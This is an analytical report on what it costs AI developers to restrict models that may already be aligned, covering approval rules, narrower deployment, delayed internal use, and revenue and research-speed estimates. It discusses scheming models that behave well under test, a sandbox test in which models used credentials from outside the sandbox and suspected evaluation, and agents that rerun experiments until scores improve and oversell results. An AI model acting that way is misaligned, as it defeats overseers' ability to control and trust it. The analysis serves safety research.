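# The competitive cost of restricting AI models that may already be aligned

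## Why a developer might restrict a model that may be aligned

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train advanced AI models by adjusting billions of numbers inside each model until its outputs score well on a very large range of tasks. Nobody writes the model's goals into it or can yet read them reliably from the numbers. The developer must therefore rely mostly on the model's behaviour to decide whether it may act without a person's approval, who may use it, and how much of the company's own research it may take over.

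An *aligned* model is one whose goals and conduct match what its developer and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. *Scheming* means behaving well in training and tests in order to pursue other goals later. A model is *possibly aligned* if it behaves well but existing evidence cannot rule out scheming. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

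A *restriction* is a limit that a developer places on its own model's autonomy, deployment or delegated work because the model may be misaligned. The restriction may prevent serious harm if the model is scheming, but if the model is aligned, the developer gives up useful work without making anyone safer. Rivals that don't adopt the restriction can still get such work from their models.

### Why good behaviour fits both kinds of model

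Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examines how likely scheming is. It borrows a toy example from Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A developer trains a robot to go to location A, but the robot has picked up a lasting goal of reaching location B. If it heads for B during training, the training process will alter it, so it goes to A until training ends and then goes to B. A robot whose goal was to reach A would have left the same training record.

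A misaligned model with goals of its own has a reason to look aligned. If a company discovered that its model was misaligned, it would keep the model away from customers, security-critical code and important decisions, and would probably retrain it or shut it down. The more the company would trust a model that looks aligned, the stronger this reason becomes.

Carlsmith argues that performing well in training may be a good way for a model to gain power later. If so, a very wide variety of goals would lead a model to perform well, since power helps with almost anything, whereas the goals of a well-performing model that is *not* scheming have to be much more specific. Training might then produce a scheming goal simply because there are so many of them. Carlsmith calls this a counting argument, and he thinks most other arguments for expecting scheming rest on some version of it.

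He also explains how the count can mislead. Suppose there were 2<sup>100</sup> scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. A hundred training updates that each halved the number of scheming goals remaining would cancel that advantage, provided training selects against scheming at all. It may well do so, because a schemer has to spend effort working out what its trainers want to see and checking whether it is time to act, while a model without hidden plans can spend that effort on the task. It is also unclear whether scheming would protect a model's goals, since training might keep changing them however well the model performs.

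Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, is somewhat better than human level and was trained with the standard methods of 2023. He says the number comes from his gut, and some researchers would go lower. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) relays a warning that research on scheming resembles the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which scientists read too much human-like thinking into animal behaviour. That is a good reason to distrust dramatic readings of individual experiments, but it does not reduce the probability to zero, and even a probability well below 25% would be a problem for a developer.

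### How far tests can settle the question

Some kinds of misalignment are fairly easy to expose. If a model cares only about its score, the developer can offer it a high score for bad behaviour, make sure it knows the offer is real, and watch what it does. Carlsmith calls this an honest test, as opposed to a trap, which depends on fooling the model. Honest tests work much less well on a schemer, because the developer does not know what the schemer wants and so does not know what to offer, and because the schemer may expect to gain more by waiting.

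Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* argues that searching, before deployment, for situations in which a model does something very bad can reveal scheming but can hardly rule it out. Deliberate sabotage would be strong evidence of scheming, but a clean result is only weak evidence against it, because a capable schemer would probably produce one too. Messy results are hard to interpret. Models make inexplicable mistakes, so a security hole in a model's code may be an honest error, and a sufficiently aggressive search will make almost any model misbehave.

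Redwood Research measures the strength of test evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely a result is if the model is not scheming than if it is. A developer that starts out thinking there is a 20% chance its model is scheming needs a factor of about 20 to cut the chance of deploying a schemer to about 1%. The author thinks this kind of testing might deliver a factor of 2, and finds it hard to see how it would deliver 10. A factor of 2 turns odds of one to four into odds of one to eight, which lowers the probability of scheming from 20% to about 11%, so the developer still can't be confident that its model is aligned.

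Anthropic's results from November 2026 show the same difficulty in a real model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The model could complete most of the tasks only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The rate could have fallen because the model behaves better or because it is better at spotting tests. Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes their conduct in real settings harder to predict. Anthropic rated the risk as low based on the sandbox results together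 with training monitoring, reviews of transcripts of internal use, outside testing and studies of the model's internal workings.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts in companies, government, NGOs and universities, reports that they disagree about the value of staged misalignment tests. It concludes that current oversight methods largely work for current models, but identifies more than twenty ways in which those methods could degrade. By December 2026, Taylor and colleagues had found that many of the properties behind successful monitoring were weakening, some faster than they had expected. A developer therefore cannot count on the uncertainty clearing up if it waits a few months.

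### Three ways to hold a model back

*Limited autonomy* means a person approves the consequential steps. A model that maintains an online shop might rewrite the checkout page by itself, but an engineer has to read the change before customers see it. The developer loses the engineer's time and the hours the finished change spends waiting for review.

*Narrower deployment* means fewer users, tasks or tools. A developer might sell an office assistant that reads a customer's email and drafts replies, but leave out the tool that sends them. Anthropic's latest release narrows deployment by offering one underlying model in two versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security. The public gets Fable, which blocks high-risk cybersecurity work and most biology research, while organisations have to apply to a verification programme for fuller access through Mythos. These limits exist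 mainly because of what people might do with the model, so they are not restrictions in the sense used here, but the effect is much the same for a customer who cannot get the full model.

*Slower delegation* means that people keep doing or checking research and decisions that a model could already handle. For example, a laboratory might let a model run only the experiments its scientists have chosen, even though the model could choose them itself. This restriction mostly affects internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, so outsiders may never notice it. It can still slow the company's research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that AI makes research progress inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, with a plausible range of roughly 1.6 to 2.3. If that is right, a company in Anthropic's position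 that kept AI out of its research altogether would lose nearly half its research speed.

### The four outcomes

The model is either aligned or scheming, and the developer either restricts it or trusts it. In the table, *c* is the cost of restricting, *L* is the harm the restriction would prevent, and *s* is the share of that harm the developer would bear.

| | The model is aligned | The model is scheming |
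|---|---|---|
| The developer restricts it | Pays *c*, prevents nothing | Pays *c*, prevents harm *L* |
| The developer trusts it | Gets the model's full work, no harm follows | Gets the model's full work until harm *L* occurs, and bears *s* × *L* of it |

The cost *c* appears in both cells of the top row, but the benefit appears in only one. Restricting even a *scheming* model has a cost, because a schemer behaves well until it sees a chance to misbehave. Carlsmith points out that a very cautious schemer might do a great deal of valuable work in the meantime, even on safety. Restricting it gives up some of that work.

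The developer may never find out whether the model was aligned. If it restricts the model and nothing bad happens, the model may have been aligned, or it may have been a schemer that had no opportunity to act. Either way, the company can see the lost sales and slower research, but not any harm the restrictions may have prevented. This makes restrictions hard to defend inside a company even when they were the right choice.

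### When restricting is worth it

Let *p* be the probability that the model is scheming. A developer that trusts the model expects to lose *p* × *s* × *L*. A developer that restricts it loses *c* for certain. If the developer looks only to its own interests, it should restrict when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*,

or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c* / (*s* × *L*).

The share *s* matters because a company can lose no more than it has. If a scheming model did damage on a national scale, the developer might go bankrupt, and the public would bear the rest of the harm. Society as a whole bears all the harm, so *s* equals 1 for society.

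In an invented example, a restriction costs 2 units (*c* = 2) and prevents a harm of 100 units (*L* = 100), of which the developer would bear a tenth (*s* = 0.1). The developer restricts only if *p* is above 2 / (0.1 × 100), or 20%. Society would want the restriction whenever *p* is above 2 / 100, or 2%. Between those two figures, a developer that reasons correctly about its own interests will trust a model that everyone else would want it to restrict.

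Imperfect tests can leave a developer inside that gap. The red-teaming argument starts with *p* at 20%, which is also this developer's threshold. A clean test with a Bayes factor of 2 lowers *p* to 11%, which gives the developer a clear case for trusting the model. But 11% is still more than five times society's threshold of 2%. Bringing *p* below 2% would take a Bayes factor of a little over 12, which is more than such tests would probably provide, according to the red-teaming argument.

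The rule can also be applied to one restriction at a time, which is closer to how companies decide. Requiring a person's approval before a model transfers money is a small burden and might prevent a lot of harm. Requiring approval for every line of code it writes would be a much larger burden and prevent few additional disasters. A developer can sensibly adopt the first restriction and reject the second without changing its estimate of *p*.

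The argument so far applies even to a company with no competitors, for which *c* is mostly delay, because customers wait and the research gets done later. A company with rivals may also lose customers who won't wait, and perhaps its lead, which is how many months before its nearest rival it reaches a given level of capability. These losses are part of what researchers call the alignment tax, the total a developer gives up to make or keep a system safe. In formal models of AI races, they give developers a reason to take fewer precautions.

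In the example, a small increase in *c* is enough to change the developer's decision. At Carlsmith's 25%, the developer expects to lose 2.5 units if it trusts the model, so it restricts the model while *c* is 2. If competition raises *c* to 3, the developer's threshold rises to 30% and it stops restricting the model. Society's threshold need not change, because when a customer leaves for a rival, the rival gains the sale that the developer loses. Unless the rival's model is more dangerous or less useful, society is no worse off and still wants the restriction at any probability above 2%.

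## What limits on autonomy and deployment cost in performance and sales

To apply the rule *p* × *s* × *L* > *c*, a developer needs a rough estimate of *c*, the cost of the restriction. Safety researchers were writing about the alignment tax years before companies sold AI agents. Their definitions help identify what a developer loses by restricting a model, although they mostly concern the cost of training a model to be aligned, and a restriction serves a different purpose.

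### The alignment tax from Christiano to Cotton-Barratt

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* defines the term as "the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI". According to *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, and Paul Christiano popularized the term. In 2019 Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described two ways of dealing with the tax. Developers can pay it, either because someone persuades them individually or because they find a way to coordinate. Researchers can also reduce it by advancing the kinds of algorithm they already know how to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align.

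A restriction such as an approval rule does not make the next model any easier to align, so the developer gives up performance and sales again with every release until someone finds a better way to tell whether a model is aligned.

The Alignment Forum's entry, by markovial and Dakara, describes two extremes. With *No Tax*, aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With *Max Tax*, aligning a system removes all of its performance, so the only choice is between deploying an unaligned system and deploying none. They expect the real case to fall in between. Restrictions can come close to either extreme. Requiring approval for an occasional money transfer has almost no effect on performance or sales, while a model that the company never releases earns nothing from customers.

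These definitions compare an aligned system with an unaligned one. A restriction doesn't change the model's goals, so the right comparison is between the same model with and without the restriction. If the model is already aligned, the developer loses performance or sales to the restriction on top of what it gave up to align the model, because it cannot tell that the alignment succeeded.

Around the start of 2023 Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. *Performance taxes* are "performance regressions caused via alignment compared to an unaligned baseline". *Development taxes* are "effort or expenses incurred for aligning the model", such as researchers' time, computing power and payments to people who rate the model's answers. *Time-to-deployment taxes* are the "wall-clock time taken to produce a sufficiently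 aligned model from a pretrained model". A pretrained model has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained in how to behave. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes a similar division into performance, cost and date, and shows that a method can do well on one and badly on another. It suggests that training AI systems to have human values would reduce performance only a little but would probably take longer to get working than other approaches.

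Leike also proposed measuring the performance tax as the percentage of extra computing power the more aligned model needs when running to match the baseline's performance. If the model matches the baseline only when the developer runs it twice and keeps the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four runs on a tenth of all tasks and one run on the rest, Leike puts the tax at 40%, though counting only the extra runs, as in the first example, gives 30%.

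The development tax is the easiest part for companies to report. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. More recently, Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Neither figure is very useful for judging the effect of restrictions, because an approval rule takes little research to write but later slows work and reduces sales.

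*Safety tax functions* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2024) lets the safety tax vary as a technology becomes more powerful. The tax at a given capability is the work needed to make the technology safe enough to avert the risk at that capability, divided by the work needed to reach the capability, with both measured in dollars or researcher-months. At a constant tax of 10%, a developer spends a tenth as much on safety as on capability.

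The shape of the function depends on the problem. Some problems are "once-and-done". After engineers had error-correcting codes, for example, they could keep using them on noisy signals with trivial effort. Other problems are ongoing, such as computer security, where each advance in the underlying systems creates new vulnerabilities. Many problems combine the two, requiring a big effort at first and a smaller, continuing one afterward. Cotton-Barratt expects that the tax will typically rise to a peak before it settles, and that for AI the peak will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

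The tax also depends on how much safety the developer wants. Cotton-Barratt draws a set of curves he calls safety contours, each showing the investment needed to keep the risk within a given tolerance. The curves lie close together when people understand a problem well, and far apart when they don't know how hard it is. They may stay far apart if developers cannot find out whether their precautions have worked, which is roughly the position of developers that cannot rule out scheming. One developer might think a light check is enough and another might want a very heavy one, with no test result to show which is right.

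### An agent that waits for approval

Suppose an agent takes 2 minutes per step and must wait 10 minutes for a person's approval at every fifth step. Five steps then take 20 minutes instead of 10, which halves the agent's output from 30 steps an hour to 15.

If the agent becomes ten times faster but the person does not, each step takes 12 seconds, so five steps take 1 minute of work and 10 minutes of waiting. The restricted agent then completes about 27 steps an hour, less than twice as many as before the speedup, while an unrestricted one would complete 300.

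In general, if a step takes *t* minutes, an approval takes *w* minutes and the agent needs one every *k* steps, the restriction multiplies the time by

1 + *w* / (*k* × *t*).

As *t* shrinks, the second term grows without limit, but the restricted agent can never complete more than *k* steps every *w* minutes. Here that is 30 steps an hour, which a slow agent without approvals can already match.

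The time an agent needs depends heavily on how often it asks for approval. The table gives this time as a multiple of what the agent would need without approvals.

| A person approves | Agent takes 2 minutes a step | Agent takes 12 seconds a step |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 6 | 51 |
| Every fifth step | 2 | 11 |
| Every fiftieth step | 1.1 | 2 |

The rows resemble Cotton-Barratt's contours, with lost time in place of investment. In every row, checks slow a faster agent by a larger factor. A developer that will let checks at most double the time a task takes can check every fifth step of the slow agent but only every fiftieth step of the fast one. A scheming model would then have 49 consecutive unchecked steps instead of four. Competition can therefore weaken a restriction even if nobody at the company decides that the model has become more trustworthy.

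Leike's measure does not fit this case well because it assumes that the developer can recover the lost performance with more computing power. More computing power does not shorten the wait if each step depends on the one before.

If the work consists of many separate tasks, the developer can avoid much of the waiting by running several agents at once, so that some can work while others wait. The limit is then the reviewer's time. Suppose the reviewer spends 2 of the 10 minutes reading the request and the rest on other agents' requests. One reviewer can then handle 30 approvals an hour, enough for 150 steps, however fast the agents are. It would take ten slow agents or five to six fast ones to keep the reviewer fully busy. Without approvals, the slow agents would complete 300 steps an hour and the fast ones about 1,650.

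More reviewers would raise the limit, but their wages don't fall along with the price of AI. Processing text with AI cost 97% less in autumn 2026 than at the end of 2024, down from $17 to 50 cents, according to Morningstar data in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour, so a two-minute check costs $2. If five steps of an agent's work also cost $2 at the end of 2024, the check doubled the price of the work. After a 97% fall, the same five steps would cost 6 cents, and the check would make them more than thirty times as expensive. The work would cost more if agents now processed more text per step, but they would have to process far more for it to cost as much as the check again.

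### Selling to fewer customers

Limits on autonomy also reduce a developer's sales, because an agent generates no charges while it waits. In the first half of 2026, 83% of Anthropic's revenue depended on how much customers used its models, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). Under usage-based pricing, an agent that completes half as many steps an hour brings in roughly half as much revenue, unless the customer runs a second agent.

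If customers used Anthropic's models less, its costs would not fall in proportion. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) describes the S-1 prospectus that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. Anthropic has promised at least $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft for computing, and must pay most of it whether or not it uses the capacity. In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million. If restrictions had cut paid use by 10% and costs had stayed the same, Anthropic would have lost about $1.35 billion of revenue and its operating loss would have roughly tripled. This somewhat overstates the damage, because Anthropic could have used the idle computers for research.

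A cautious developer might sell a new model only to a few large organisations that can watch it closely. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 21% of its revenue between July and September 2026, down from 36% between January and March. If Anthropic had sold only to those five, and they had bought no more than they did, it would have given up almost four-fifths of its revenue. Limiting sales this way costs more as the rest of the customer base grows.

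Turning away particular customers costs less, but still a noticeable amount. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. It kept earning money from them while it investigated, then restricted or blocked their access. These measures target misuse by people, but the estimate gives an idea of the revenue a company gives up by closing even a small part of its market.

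Customers can also choose a competitor when a product refuses legitimate requests. Leike gives the example of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious safeguards that made some legitimate uses harder. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards, and more people adopted them. Leike admits that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways.

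### Selling later

Any restriction that delays a release is expensive if models lose their value quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's account of the S-1. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and it grew by 145% in the second quarter and 45% in the third, which implies about $16.8 billion for the third quarter. If the 80% refers to that quarter, models under six months old brought in about $4.5 billion a month.

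A month's delay would cost far less than $4.5 billion. Customers who can't get the new model often keep paying for the old one. A company that releases models frequently will also earn most of its revenue from recent models because its customers upgrade, even if none of them would have left without the upgrade. And since Anthropic's releases overlap, delaying one model leaves other recent ones on sale. We can't tell from the published figure how much of the revenue from recent models depends on their being new. If a tenth did, a month without any recent models would cost around $450 million, and if half did, more than $2 billion.

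There is some reason to think the share is substantial. Anthropic told investors in a draft prospectus that new models drive customers' use and therefore its revenue, according to a Reuters report relayed by Dagens PS in *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Many of its largest customers have no long-term contracts and can cut their spending or leave. Neither Anthropic, OpenAI nor Google has led the market for long, so a company with a new model has to earn what it can before a rival overtakes it.

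A delay does more competitive harm when a rival will soon release a better model. If a finished model would be the best on the market for six months, until a competitor releases a better one on a date the developer cannot influence, holding it back for one month removes a sixth of its lead, and three months removes half. A one-month delay would remove less than 2% of a five-year lead. Training a model to behave well can take months. Leike wrote that the process took about nine months for GPT-3, and that OpenAI had later cut it to about three by reusing data and code. A nine-month delay would outlast the six-month lead in this example. Leike also warned that the saving might not last, because more capable models will at some point need new alignment methods.

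A delayed model may also sell for less. The price drop from $17 to 50 cents averages about 15% a month over 22 months, though the prices of the leading models have not followed that average closely. Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September 2026, two months after OpenAI made a fivefold cut.

Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not ...". This shows that a leading developer sees its own precautions as a possible handicap. It is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

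It is less clear how large a handicap a company can survive. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can switch easily, because many could eventually leave a company that is 10% more expensive than its competitors. Prices in 2026 suggest that buyers will accept a larger price gap if a model is clearly better. The Chinese company Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. On the developer platform Vercel, such open models processed more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money customers spent there.

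The Vercel figures suggest that a developer with a lead can charge for it, and can afford some extra cost in running its models safely. This is consistent with Leike's argument, which was about companies with equally capable models. A restriction that uses up the lead is harder to bear. If open models are four months behind, a developer that holds its best model back for longer than that, with no newer model on sale, will be competing with models that customers can download for free.

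### When the tax is zero or negative

But alignment work has often made models more useful. Leike reports that when OpenAI trained the first version of InstructGPT, its scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation, and that mixing the original training data back in recovered most of the loss. In OpenAI's comparisons, human judges preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion, even when the larger model was given examples of the task. Customers got better answers from a model less than a hundredth of the size, and in that sense the performance tax was strongly negative.

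Leike argues that pretrained models are hard to use because they continue the text they are given instead of helping with the request. Given a request for five dinner ideas, such a model may produce more requests of the same kind, as if completing a page from a web forum. Training it to follow instructions makes it both better aligned and more useful, because customers and safety researchers want the same change. Leike adds that these comparisons leave out content restrictions, which could still impose a tax if the model refuses legitimate requests.

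Unlike training, withholding autonomy or access does not make a model more useful. Having to wait for approval does not make an agent better at its work, and customers who can't buy a model don't benefit from its good behavior. Successful training increases what a developer loses by restricting a model, because the model is more useful. But it does not make restrictions unnecessary, since a scheming model would also follow instructions.

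Approval rules are useful even if a model isn't scheming, because a reviewer can catch honest mistakes. In the earlier example, an agent waits 10 minutes for approval after every five steps. If 5% of these five-step batches contain an error that would take three hours to fix later, and the reviewer catches every one, each approval saves 9 minutes on average. A developer would want a check like that even if it were certain the model was aligned, so only the remaining minute of delay is due to guarding against scheming. If a better model makes such errors in 1% of batches, each approval saves less than 2 minutes, and more than 8 of the 10 minutes go to protection that an aligned model does not need.

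## How slower delegation of AI research can compound into a lost lead

If a developer keeps a finished model off the market for six weeks but lets its own researchers use it in the meantime, work on the next model continues at full speed. The next launch may also be six weeks late, but the delay doesn't grow.

Delays from restricting internal deployment can compound, because AI companies use their models to build better ones. Researchers have the current model write code and run experiments, so a better model speeds up work on the next one, which then speeds up work on the one after that. People still direct the work, but this is an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. A developer that keeps its researchers on an older model finishes the next model late, so it also gets the next speed-up late. If it then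 waits again before using the new model, it falls further behind.

### Two invented developers

A *waiting period* is a fixed time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to build more capable ones. Suppose the next model would take people *W* months to build without AI, and that they work *s* times as fast with the newest model and *r* times as fast with the one before. A developer that uses the newest model at once needs *W* / *s* months. A developer with a waiting period of *w* months works at speed *r* until the period ends and at speed *s* afterwards. It needs

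*W* / *s* + *w* × (1 − *r* / *s*)

months, provided the period ends before it finishes the next model. The second term is the cost of waiting. If the newest model makes research twice as fast as the older one did, the developer loses half of every waiting period.

If each new model makes research *q* times as fast, then after *n* models research is *q*<sup>*n*</sup> times as fast as it was at the start, and each wait of *w* months sets it back by *w* × (1 − 1/*q*) months.

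In this invented case, two developers start with the same model, which lets them work twice as fast as people without AI. Each new model takes six months of unaided work to build and raises research speed by another 25%. One developer never waits. The table shows the number of months until each model is finished, for three possible waiting periods at the other developer, with a month counted as four weeks.

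| New model | No wait | Two weeks | Six weeks | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Second | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Third | 7.3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| Fourth | 8.9 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 10.4 |
| Fifth | 10.1 | 10.5 | 11.3 | 12.2 |

A six-week wait adds 0.3 months to the development of every model after the first. This delay takes up a growing share of development time because models arrive faster and faster. The rival spends 2.4 months on the second model but only 1.2 months on the fifth. By the fifth model, the developer is 1.2 months behind. A six-week product delay would put it 1.5 months behind from the first launch, and the research lag doesn't exceed that until the seventh model. With a three-month wait, new models arrive before the wait for the last one is over, so researchers sometimes work with a model two generations old.

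The gap stops widening once new models no longer make research faster, because *r* then equals *s* and waiting no longer sets the slower developer back. If each model's gain is half the one before (25%, then 12.5%, and so on), six-week waits never put the developer more than about 0.65 months behind in total. Harder research does not stop the gap from widening by itself. It raises *W*, which doesn't affect the time lost per wait, so the developer loses as much time with each wait as before, but the losses come further apart.

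A permanent limit widens the gap even without compounding. If a company never delegates certain work and its research is always 10% slower as a result, it needs 13.3 months to make the progress its rival makes in 12.

### What companies report about their own research

A real developer's loss would depend on how much AI speeds up research and how much each new model adds. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude's share had passed 90% by September, and that code per engineer over the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Anthropic warned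 in June that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity.

Staff estimates are lower. In March 2026, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller. A survey by METR (2026) supports this caution, since respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. METR's staff, who knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated such gains, reported the smallest gains. Value is the better guide to a lead, because doing many minor tasks faster may not bring the next model much closer.

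Anthropic's amended S-1 presents the company's own use of Claude as part of the case for investing, saying that the computing power devoted to it is "continuously accelerating our pace of development and further strengthening our leadership position". This internal use, valued at the prices customers pay, overtook Anthropic's monthly spending on staff, excluding stock, in April 2026, and it grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Zvi Mowshowitz reads the original filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not get AI to build AI. Like the filing's warning about safety measures, these statements are weak evidence about the size of the effect, but they suggest that Anthropic would see a long waiting period as a threat to its business.

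OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes close to estimating how much researchers would lose under a ban. It asked OpenAI's researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These are opinions about losing agents altogether, whereas a waiting period would leave researchers with the previous agents.

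METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closer to testing the choice between an older and a newer model. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a script for training a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to achieve what the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If all research sped up this much, staff who had to keep using the older model would lose 44% of the time they spent waiting for the newer one, or about 2.7 weeks out of six. The loss is probably smaller for most research. This was a pilot on one task with an easily measured result, and Anthropic had released at least one other model between the two.

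### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR looked for the effect of all this on the models. Anthropic gave METR access to the company for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

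Mowshowitz quotes METR's main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic's models would have improved at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI, instead of twice.

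Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so that confidential information would not speed up other developers. The published scores also allow a lower estimate. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR also gets 1.4 when it includes other developers' models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities.

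OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the technology site iXBT, reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the same index. Epoch AI's estimate for the period since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is only 17% higher, but the two periods overlap, so the comparison understates any acceleration.

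Anthropic has since accepted that the effect is large. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

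How much a waiting period sets a developer back depends on how much each new model adds, which can't be inferred from a doubled pace alone. The nearest evidence comes from informal polls at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. That estimate is hard to reconcile with models that improve only twice as fast. Either the staff are overestimating or something other than their own work is holding research back.

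### What holds research back

Models still do badly at carrying out a whole research project alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Each model got 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong existing method to improve on. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch AI allowed for its slower training. Fable 5 produced no useful improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them better scores, and their write-ups oversold the results. Newer models that already knew of the human method still did not fully match it.

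AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar failure. Researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing. The original authors rejected both resulting papers. The agents had dropped promising ideas because of poor data, and they stopped before spending half of their budget for using AI models.

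These results don't contradict METR's estimate, because METR found that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting researchers rather than working by itself. They suggest that how much a developer loses by delegating more slowly depends heavily on which work it withholds. A developer that lets its staff use a new model under close supervision, but doesn't let the model run projects alone, might keep most of the present gain. That could change quickly. According to 80,000 Hours, by August 2026 Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. At OpenAI, agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March.

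Human judgement may remain scarce for longer. iXBT reports that OpenAI's researchers told the company that the key ideas behind its latest models had come mostly from people. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a research session better than its staff had. In 129 cases where the researcher had taken a detour, a second Claude that could see how the session turned out preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the second Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

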